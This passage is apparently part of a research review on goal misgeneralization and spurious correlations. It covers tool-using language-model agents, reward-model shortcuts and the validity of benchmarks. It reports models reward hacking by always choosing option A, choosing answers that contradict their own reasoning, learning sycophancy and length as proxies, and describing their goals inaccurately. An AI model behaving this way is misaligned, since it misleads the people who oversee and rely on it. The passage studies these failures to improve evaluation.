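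A fixed exploration policy, either random or scripted to visit both targets, provides a baseline when run on the training levels. If location predicts the signal in the trained agent's log but not under the fixed policy, the agent's behavior created the correlation. If the correlation appears in both, the layout probably contributes to it, as in Key2Door, where even a random agent usually has the key by the time it reaches the door.

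The same policy can help compare training methods. One method may produce fewer misgeneralizing agents only because it explores more and so meets more counterexamples. Using the same recorded data for every method removes that difference, but Suau and colleagues cite evidence that agents trained only on other agents' experience tend to perform poorly, because some actions are rare in the data. *Deep SPI* (2025) describes a related danger for agents that plan with a learned model of the environment. The model may be wrong about situations that the data-collecting policy seldom visited, and the agent may choose an action because of that error. Comparisons on recorded data therefore need a capability control too.

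The records should also identify the policy that produced each trajectory. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) constructs a case in which an agent's stored memories link exploring in a spiral to success. The hidden cause is the quality of the policy that explored that way, but the memories do not record that quality. An experimenter who knew each policy's quality could compare spiral routes with other routes taken by equally good policies.

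## Applying the design to language-model agents

A language model is a network pretrained to predict text in a very large collection of documents. It can act as an agent by writing requests to tools, such as web search or a Python interpreter, and reading the results. When developers train such an agent by reinforcement learning, the training questions take the place of levels, and a spurious correlation can influence which tool the agent chooses.

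Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested this with the groups that Sagawa and colleagues had defined for classifiers. They took 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 math questions from a collection called DeepMath, for which Python is useful. In each training run they attached one meaningless cue to every question of one kind, for example:

| Question | With cue | Without cue |
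|---|---|---|
| Factual (search helps) | 500 | 0 |
| Math (Python helps) | 0 | 500 |

The useful tool corresponds to the label in Waterbirds, and the cue corresponds to the background. Two of the four groups are empty, as in the version of Waterbirds without counterexamples. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained for 30 steps. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whatever tools it used.

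### The same question with and without the cue

At test, Yang and colleagues gave the agent each question $x$ twice, once with the cue and once without, and compared how often it called the tool $T$ that the cue had accompanied in training:

$$\Delta = \hat{\pi}(T \mid x, \text{cue}) - \hat{\pi}(T \mid x)$$

Like showing a network one digit in both colors, the pairing keeps the difficulty of the task fixed.

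Three of the cues had some association with searching. One looked like a label from a web index, one was a reference tag, and one was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. After training with these cues on factual questions, the agents searched more often on math questions that contained them. The math questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that was not part of the training data.

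| Cue | DeepMath, searches with / without cue | Difference (points) | GSM8K, searches with / without cue | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | 39.2 |
| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | 20.1 |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | 9.5 |

The cue might affect an agent that had never trained with it, so the experiment needs a baseline. An agent trained on the same questions without cues searched 1.4 points more often on GSM8K when the web-index label was present. Nearly all of the 39.2 points therefore come from training with the cue. But each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences between the three cues may be partly due to chance.

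Code-related cues, such as a notebook cell header, had little effect when they accompanied the math questions. The largest increase in Python calls on factual questions was 5.2 points, for a line that normally opens a Python script. An agent trained without cues showed an increase of 4.1 points for the same line.

### Why the final answer can hide the shortcut

With the web-index label, the share of GSM8K questions on which the agent searched rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. An agent can search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. Someone who measured only accuracy would probably dismiss the 1.4-point difference.

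With the answer-format instruction, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.4% to 81.6%, a loss of 11.8 points, while the search rate rose by only 9.5 points. If that rate is the share of questions on which the agent searched, unnecessary searches cannot explain the entire loss, and the cue must also have affected the answers in some other way. Tool calls and accuracy measure different effects, so an experimenter should report both.

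The training reward has the same blind spot. A math question with the cue looks like a counterexample, but an agent that searches and then answers correctly gets full reward. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, such a question may not distinguish the intended goal from the proxy at all. This could explain why Yang and colleagues needed so many of them. They repeated the experiment with the answer-format instruction while varying the share of cued training questions that were factual:

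| Factual share of cued questions | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

In the coin game, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of levels made a clear difference. Here, the model still used the shortcut when a fifth of the cued questions were math questions. The sharp drop between 80% and 70% suggests a threshold, but its position is uncertain because each row reports only one run.

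### Does the agent have to learn the tool first?

Yang and colleagues propose that a cue becomes attached to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well, which would explain the difference between search and Python. During training, accuracy on a validation set of factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%.

Their own test results make "competence" a questionable name for this. Without cues, training raised accuracy on the factual test questions from 25.4% to 55.2%, while accuracy on DeepMath fell slightly, from 58.2% to 56.4%. The agent ended up about equally accurate on both, but it had improved only on the factual questions.

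The training method suggests another explanation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the average for that question. If searching turns wrong answers into right ones, GRPO reinforces searching in the presence of the cue. If running Python rarely changes whether the answer is right, GRPO does little to reinforce it. The two explanations make different predictions about a tool that the agent already uses reliably before training. The competence explanation predicts that a cue could become associated with that tool, whereas the reinforcement explanation predicts a weak effect because the agent has little left to learn.

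A further experiment swapped the cues. The table gives the largest increase in calls for each combination, in percentage points:

| Questions that carried the cue in training | Search-related cues | Code-related cues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 39.2 more searches on math | 3.5 more searches on math |
| Math | 2.2 more Python calls on factual questions | 5.2 more Python calls on factual questions |

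The two cells in the top row use the same questions and tool and differ only in the cue, so the much smaller effect of code-related cues suggests that the meaning of the cue matters. The bottom-left cell provides little evidence about competence, because a mismatched cue had little effect even on the task the agent did learn.

The evidence that the shortcut depends on competence therefore comes from comparing search-related cues on factual questions with code-related cues on math questions. Those conditions differ in the task, the tool and the cue, as well as in how much the agent learned. No condition pairs a code-related cue with a math task on which Python clearly improves the agent's accuracy. If the shortcut appeared in that condition, but not in a shorter run on the same task that ended before the agent improved, the competence explanation would be much stronger.

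Experimenters also need to measure separately how closely each cue matches the tool. The answer-format instruction does not mention searching, yet it produced more extra searches on DeepMath than the reference tag did. Before training, none of the three search-related cues changed the search rate on math by more than 0.4 points, so counting calls would not have shown which cue matched best. Experimenters could instead measure how much each cue changes the probability of a search request, even when the agent almost never makes one.

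### A penalty for unnecessary calls

Yang and colleagues then added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool, and each call it labeled unnecessary reduced the score by 0.5 points. A correct answer scored 0.5 instead of 1 with one such call, and 0 with two.

After training with the penalty, the agents searched on at most 0.3% of math questions, with or without the cue. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 88.8% and 92.8%. But the published results for these agents cover only math questions, and an agent that had nearly stopped searching on all questions would also show no effect of the cue. Testing the same agents on factual questions would show whether they still search when it helps.

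The penalty also changes the reward, so the result doesn't show that the original reward could have produced the intended behavior. It directly discourages needless tool calls, and the designer has to know that the problem is in tool choice. Group labels also require the designer to know the source of the problem, though the judge that applies the penalty doesn't need a list of cues.

### Shortcuts inside a learned reward

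The judge can make mistakes too, and then the reward itself is wrong. This is common when developers train a second network, the reward model, on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and the network learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The reward model uses the same formula that Brown and Young used to predict which of two objects an agent would choose.

A reward model is trained much like a classifier and can learn shortcuts in the same way. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats length, tone and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) as proxy features. If people usually preferred the longer response because it was also more helpful, the reward model may learn to reward length.

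Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured such shortcuts in reward models that judge answers about images. They trained on each of three preference datasets and tested on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on held-out data from the training dataset and 68.1% on the others. Models given only the text averaged just 1.2 points below the full models on held-out data from their own dataset, so the text alone was usually enough to identify the preferred answer.

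Length is part of the explanation. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of training pairs in one dataset and 31.5% in another, so a rule that always picks the longer answer would be somewhat useful in the first and misleading in the second, like color in Colored MNIST. But balancing the lengths lowered the text-only models' accuracy only slightly, so other clues remained.

Li and colleagues also used the text-only models to split the test data. The full model's accuracy was 39.5 points lower on average on pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on the rest. Splitting the data this way can find something like the rare groups in Waterbirds without labeling the proxy, although some of those pairs may simply be harder. Giving more weight to training pairs on which a text-only model failed raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%.

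An agent trained on a flawed reward model may write needlessly long answers because the reward model scores them higher. If so, the failure is reward misspecification, because the shortcut is in the reward model and the agent has learned the reward correctly. An experimenter who wants to study goal misgeneralization with a learned reward therefore has to check first that the reward is correct on the training episodes.

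### A habit or a goal?

In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, the reward was correct on every training question, but "search when you see the label" is still better described as a shortcut policy than as a goal. A single reaction to a piece of text explains it, just as "keep going" explains a straight walk across a grid. The agent also lost almost no reward on GSM8K with the web-index label, so its behavior does not meet Langosco and colleagues' condition that test reward be low.

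Observing how an agent responds to obstacles would give stronger evidence of a goal than counting its tool calls. If the search tool returned an error, an agent that searches only out of habit might go on to solve the problem, while one that was trying to get information from the web might rephrase the request or look for another route. The experimenter could also record whether the agent uses what it finds.

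In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) studied a simpler shortcut that does lower the reward at test. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the correct answer in training. The test had 135 questions with the correct answer in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. When trained on the same questions with the answer options shuffled, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Larger models from the same family mostly did not rely on the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B did.

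The models also wrote out their reasoning, which allowed an unusually direct check of whether they could still solve the problems. In one example, a model correctly calculated an answer of 2, which was option D, and then chose A. For Qwen2.5-3B, a language model acting as judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice on 66% of questions, compared with 6% after shuffled training. Even a model that always chose A would be wrong on only about 75% of questions, so by the judge's labels, most of the errors came from choosing the wrong option after reasoning correctly. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found this mismatch on only 19% of questions. Both checks found the mismatch, but its true rate is uncertain.

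Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. But "Choose A" is again a simple rule, and their training may have encouraged the models to learn it separately from the reasoning. In the first stage the models gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the letter before the reasoning. The reasoning came first only in the last stage. Training models in the final format throughout would show how much this order matters.

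They also swapped the options on a non-math question about whether to earn money by killing people or through honest work. The Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained with the answer at A chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. Without the swap, the result would have looked like a change in the model's values. After 200 more training steps on shuffled math questions, the model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A, so the extra training had not removed the shortcut everywhere.

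### What the model brings from pretraining

The agents in the coin game and the cheese maze started from random weights, so any association between the coin and the wall came from their training levels. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about search engines, Python and multiple-choice tests. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that, when several tools could do a job, the strongest predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request in meaning. Further pretraining on text about one tool made the model choose that tool more often, though it never became the dominant choice. Removing every correlation from the reinforcement learning data would leave such preferences in place.

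Reinforcement learning can also enlarge an existing preference between two behaviors that earn the same reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze an idealized model that follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, where training changes only these probabilities. Let $r^*$ be the highest expected reward of any policy and $\bar{R}$ the current average. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn $r^*$, their equations imply

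$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar{R}).$$

When two policies earn the same reward, the more common one grows faster as long as other policies pull the average reward down. Suppose a model initially follows the intended policy 20% of the time, a proxy policy 30% of the time and a useless policy 50% of the time. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. By the time the useless policy has fallen to 1%, the model follows the proxy about 82% of the time and the intended policy about 17% of the time.

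Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately trained a small model to have two policies, presented as personas named Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked "Distribution: B", and Bob did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. This shows that two models trained on the same rewards can generalize differently because of what they could do beforehand. It doesn't show how often this outcome occurs naturally, since the experimenters built it in.

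Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, controlled a model's earlier associations in a setting closer to a choice between goals. The model assigns trading crews to jobs in an invented world. Its motive could be to follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest jobs that year, or to hire the cheapest crew. Before teaching the task, the researchers trained the model on documents about dispatchers with one motive or the other, totaling 190 million tokens (pieces of text). They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where the motives conflicted.

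| Earlier documents | Test choices that match them, ambiguous demonstrations only | With 2% of demonstrations favoring the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 46% |

The ambiguous demonstrations were the same in both rows, so the earlier documents determined which motive the model followed. But 164 conflicting demonstrations undid most of the documents' influence. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model kept using the shortcut despite a far larger share of counterexamples. Each conflicting demonstration shows the model the exact choice to make, whereas training on a cued math question may not penalize the model for searching.

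After the 2% of conflicting demonstrations, the charter-trained model followed the charter much less often as the price difference between the charter's preferred crew and the cheapest one grew. The size of that difference would not affect a model that only followed the charter or only hired the cheapest crew, so neither motive alone explains its choices. In conversation, this model endorsed the charter about as often as the model that still followed it. A language model's statements about its goal can therefore be as misleading as the coin agent's value estimates.

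These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and most conditions had one training run. When Baines and colleagues trained another model with reinforcement learning and without written reasoning, the charter documents made little difference, and the models chose the lower cost by a small majority. A preference that survives one training method may not survive another.

Fine-tuning can also introduce a correlation with something in the model's own responses. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on financial advice from politically right-leaning discussions, and its answers on unrelated political topics moved to the right. Their theory assumes that a trait stands out more when the pretrained model would have been unlikely to produce it on the task. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment,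 familiar pairings of cue and tool had the larger effect. The two are compatible because supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate even unlikely responses, while reinforcement learning mainly strengthens behavior that the model already produces.

Tests should also control for the choice of model, because the same training can affect model families differently. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but produced little improvement in Llama or OLMo2 models.

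That review of the debate, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), lists three competing explanations. The training algorithm may amplify the model's habit of reasoning in code, the model may have seen the test problems in pretraining, or stronger models may benefit from such training regardless of model family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports the second explanation and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama.

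Model families also have different habits before any reinforcement learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B used code in its reasoning, while a Llama model almost never did. Since Yang and colleagues tested only one Qwen model, their result for Python may not hold for a model that starts with a different habit. Repeating the experiment with a second family would test this. A run with random rewards would add another check. If the cue still caused extra searches in that run, the agent could not have learned to follow it from rewards for correct answers.

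## Checking whether the benchmark supports its conclusion

Testing a second model family guards against one kind of mistaken conclusion. Others can come from the test set, how the experimenter chose among trained models, chance differences between training runs, or a wrong guess about what the proxy is.

### Benchmarks that disagree

If two benchmarks both measure resistance to spurious correlations, a training method that does well on one should usually do well on the other. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) checked this using published worst-group accuracies for many training methods. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA. They were negatively correlated with results on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings, where the best method on Waterbirds was second worst. Scores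 on Waterbirds and NICO++ each had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so neither benchmark had become too easy to distinguish the methods.

Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: ordinary training produces clearly different accuracies in different groups.
- Discriminative power: different training methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

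To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train the same network twice, once with ERM and once with more weight on examples from small groups, and compare how probable each version makes the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{images, reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{images, ERM network})}$$

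A large $K$ means reweighting helps a lot, so the correlation was a major source of difficulty. When $K$ is near zero or negative, something else makes the worst group hard. To check this, Bell and colleagues modified Waterbirds. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

The table gives their results for six benchmarks. The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher values are better.

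| Benchmark | Spread across groups under ERM (points) | Spread across methods (points) | $K$ | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 2.39 | 0.34 |
| Colored MNIST | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

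ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, fails all three conditions. Its groups have almost the same accuracy under ERM, so a better method has little to correct.

Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a control. Its supposed proxy is the region where each photograph was taken, but a simple classifier could not detect the region from the images. They judge that the benchmark still passes the first two conditions. Unequal accuracy across groups is therefore not enough to show that a network uses the proxy, because some groups may contain harder images.

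The low score for MultiNLI is less informative. Bell and colleagues warn that values of $K$ from text and image networks are not comparable, and only one of their other benchmarks uses text.

NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so it probably disagrees with Waterbirds because it measures a different kind of difficulty. Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners calculate $K$ for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. The method chosen this way was best or tied for best on five of eight datasets, though often by a small margin.

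Results can also conflict in experiments with agents. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, ACCEL did better than domain randomization when the proxy was the corner, but worse in the keys-and-chests task when it had to estimate the best return. An experimenter could look for the reason by training one agent on the usual mixture of levels and another on equal shares of ordinary and counterexample levels, a comparison like the one used for $K$. If the second agent did no better on new counterexample levels, those levels would probably be hard for some reason other than the proxy, such as longer routes.

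### Tests that still reward the shortcut

A test set can differ from the training set without penalizing the shortcut. Suppose the color in Colored MNIST matched the label in 85% of training images and 80% of test images. The correlation would be weaker in the test set, but a classifier that uses color would still score 80%, while one that uses the digit would score only 75%. The test favors the intended feature only if color's accuracy falls below 75%.

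One sign that a benchmark's shift doesn't penalize a useful shortcut is that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy at test, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If the shift did penalize the shortcut, relying on it more would raise training-distribution accuracy and lower test accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS.

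Many of these datasets were designed for another purpose. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of a WILDS dataset whose test images date from several years after the training images. The pictures look different, but nobody reversed a correlation. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls the first kind of change diversity shift and the second correlation shift. A method that performs well on new kinds of images may still rely on a shortcut.

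In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), training and test accuracy on Colored MNIST rose together when the training labels had little noise, but higher training accuracy went with lower test accuracy when they had more. In this version of Colored MNIST, the test labels had no noise and the color correlation was weaker in the test data than in training.

A positive relation between training-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the whole test set can also hide a negative one in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of images on which models with higher training-distribution accuracy did worse. They found such subsets, some containing more than half of the test images. This kind of search can also pick up chance patterns, so anyone who uses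 it should confirm the result on models that were not used in the search.

The same problem arises with agents when most of the moved coins lie on the usual route. An agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end will still collect those coins, and a better runner will score higher both in training and at test. Before training anything, the experimenter should calculate or simulate the return that an agent perfectly pursuing each goal would get on the test levels. If the two returns are close, the test cannot show which goal an agent has learned.

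A method's advantage can depend on the strength of the spurious correlation, so results at several strengths are more informative than a single favorable one. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods designed to generalize across domains clearly beat ERM only when the spurious correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained without the added correlation.

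### Tuning that gives away the intended feature

Training a network involves choosing settings, such as the strength of the weight penalty, and deciding when to stop. Researchers usually keep the version that does best on validation data, which the network did not train on. This choice can give the method information about which feature the designer intended.

In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy. An experimenter who selected by average accuracy on validation data with the training proportions would probably reject the adjustment, while one who selected by worst-group accuracy on balanced data would probably keep it. The labels of the rare validation images therefore affect whether the adjustment is kept, even though the network never trains on them.

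Selecting one of 20 trained models conveys at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of information, but that may be enough. Choosing between the face and the word in HappyFaces requires only one bit, provided that the candidates include a model that uses the face and another that uses the word.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, and compared nine training methods under the same conditions. For each method they tried 20 random combinations of settings and selected the best in three different ways. On Colored MNIST, with each of the three domains serving as the test domain in turn, the average test accuracies were:

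| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The 52% in the first row is an average over three test domains, and it does not mean that the networks guessed at random. When the reversed domain is the test, a network that follows color scores about 10%. When either of the other domains is the test, the training data includes the reversed domain, so color matches the training labels only 45% or 50% of the time and the digit is the better guide. A network that always followed the more predictive feature in its training data would average 53.3%.

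IRM gained 18 points from access to the test domain, and ERM gained 6.5. Without that access, IRM was at most about 2 points ahead of ERM. This supports Kamath and colleagues' concern about the original IRM experiment, where IRM's settings were chosen partly by test performance.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete without a rule for selecting its settings, and that researchers should disclose any selection on test data. Across the seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one point on average when both used the same selection rule. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from DomainBed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretraining can also leak information about the test data, and recommends testing each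 trained model on several domains.

With agents, the equivalent mistake is to choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from one point in training) by its return on counterexample levels. In the Frozen T-Maze, the return on ice rose and then fell during training. An experimenter who kept the checkpoint with the highest return on ice would report an agent that still used the signal, and would miss the failure that further training produced.

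This kind of selection also inflates the chosen checkpoint's score by chance. Suppose an agent collects 30% of moved coins on average at each of 20 checkpoints, and the experimenter tests each checkpoint on a different set of 100 levels. The best of the 20 results will be about 39% on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new levels removes this exaggeration but doesn't undo the selection, because the experimenter still used the counterexample levels to choose the checkpoint.

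The simplest remedy is to fix the number of training steps in advance, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, or to select by return on levels from the training distribution. If a method needs counterexample levels for tuning, researchers should count those levels as part of the method's data and give competing methods the same access. Testing on a different kind of counterexample would then show whether the benefit extends beyond the levels used for tuning.

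### How many training runs a claim needs

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes.

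Simplifying the maze to a 5-by-5 grid cut a training run from about 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes, which made so many runs feasible. The new mazes had no dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. During testing, an episode ended when the agent reached either object.

The first 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line and differed only in the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured capability by episode length, which averaged about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of episodes counts as a full preference for it.

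Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several showed no preference while remaining capable. When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Agents with the same training procedure and reward therefore had opposite preferences. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object, which a preference score alone would not have shown.

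A claim about what a training method produces therefore depends on the number of training runs. Ten agents tested on 1,000 levels each provide 10,000 episodes but only ten independent results about the method. If $n$ agents are trained and a share $\hat{p}$ of them prefer color, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the share among all possible runs is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

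This formula, the Wilson interval, works better with few runs than the usual estimate plus or minus two standard errors. Here are the results if 80% of the agents prefer color:

| Training runs | Agents that prefer color | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

A preference for color in eight out of ten runs is not quite enough to establish that most runs produce one. If the true share is 80%, an experiment with 20 runs has about an 80% chance of giving an interval entirely above one half, and one with 30 runs has about a 94% chance. About 30 runs is therefore a reasonable minimum for claiming a strong majority preference, and estimating the share to within 9 percentage points takes about 100. Comparing two methods takes about 80 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and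 60%.

For these calculations, the experimenter needs to decide in advance when an agent counts as preferring color, and to have a separate category for agents with no clear preference. Searching for good settings at random adds more chance variation, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits.

Detecting rare preferences takes far more runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found only one highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They tested it on 1,000 levels, so its behavior is unlikely to be due to chance in the test episodes. But one case in 512 is too few to estimate the frequency of such agents precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the true rate were 1 in 500, an experiment with ten seeds would have only a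 2% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 1,500 seeds.

### A proxy with the wrong name

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found two factors that contribute to the yellow-gem result, beyond the obvious explanation that the agent prefers color to shape.

First, an agent that went to the gem may not have been able to see the line. The original environment shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. However, the agent still preferred the gem in the original comparison in the simplified maze, where it could always see both objects, so visibility cannot be the whole explanation.

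The second was the way the agent receives color, as three separate grids for red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training target) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
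| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green grid will go to the yellow gem when the alternative is a red line, because it cannot detect the red line. This looks like a general preference for color, although the agent may never have compared yellow with red.

The researchers tested the explanation by changing one factor at a time. They first kept the yellow gem and changed only the color of the line. They then trained new agents with black backgrounds, because the original textures were not equally bright in the three grids. The results for red and green lines became much more alike, which suggests that the textures had caused part of the difference. Finally, they compared each agent's choices across two tests and found that agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56%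 of the variation in the second.

Other factors may explain the remaining variation. An agent that used only the green grid and ignored shape should have no preference between a green line and a yellow gem, since both appear in that grid. A preference for the green line therefore suggests that shape or size matters too. Another 100 agents were trained to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the target. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

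A third feature can be just as easy to miss in collected data. Stanford HAI describes a classifier for collapsed lungs that could rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If the classifier did worse on patients without tubes, the cause could be the missing tube, but untreated patients might also have milder cases that are harder to see. Comparing an X-ray with a copy that has the tube edited out would keep the severity the same.

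The same principle applies to agents. Suppose that in every training maze the mouse starts at the lower left and the cheese is at the upper right. If the mouse still goes to the upper right when the cheese is moved, it may be seeking that corner or the point farthest from its start. Starting it at the upper left distinguishes these goals, because a mouse seeking the corner would still go to the upper right, while one seeking the farthest point would go to the lower right. The permeable wall in the coin game distinguished two proxies in a similar way.

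Changing one factor at a time can miss a proxy if the agent can rely on another in its place, as Alavi found with eight redundant shortcuts. The experimenter should also keep the suspected proxy as it was in training and change all the other candidates together. If the agent's choice changes when only the suspected proxy changes, and stays the same when the other candidates change, there is much stronger evidence that the agent relies on that proxy. Both tests need a capability control, since a level with many changes may confuse the agent.

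### A checklist for builders and reviewers

| Check | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Calculate what a perfect follower of the proxy and of the intended goal would score in training and at test. | The test still rewards the shortcut, as Colored MNIST would if color were right in 80% of test images. |
| Plot training scores against test scores for many models, for the whole test set and for parts of it. | An average hides the cases where better training performance goes with worse test performance. |
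| Confirm that ordinary training fails on the test and that methods get different scores. | The benchmark has no real worst group, as with ImageNetBG. |
| Repeat the comparison on another task that is difficult for the same reason. | The ranking of methods holds only for one benchmark. |
| State which data determined the settings and the checkpoint, and give every method the same access. | Tuning supplies the answer, as it did for IRM in DomainBed. |
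| Report the number of training runs and a confidence interval across them. | Thousands of episodes from a few agents pass for evidence about a training method. |
| Report capability next to preference for every agent. | An agent that cannot reach either object seems to have no preference, or the wrong one. |
| Inspect the observations in the form the agent receives them. | The target is invisible, as the red line was in about half of the original mazes. |
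| Change each suspected proxy alone, then keep it fixed and change the others. | A third feature produces the result, as the color grids did in the maze. |
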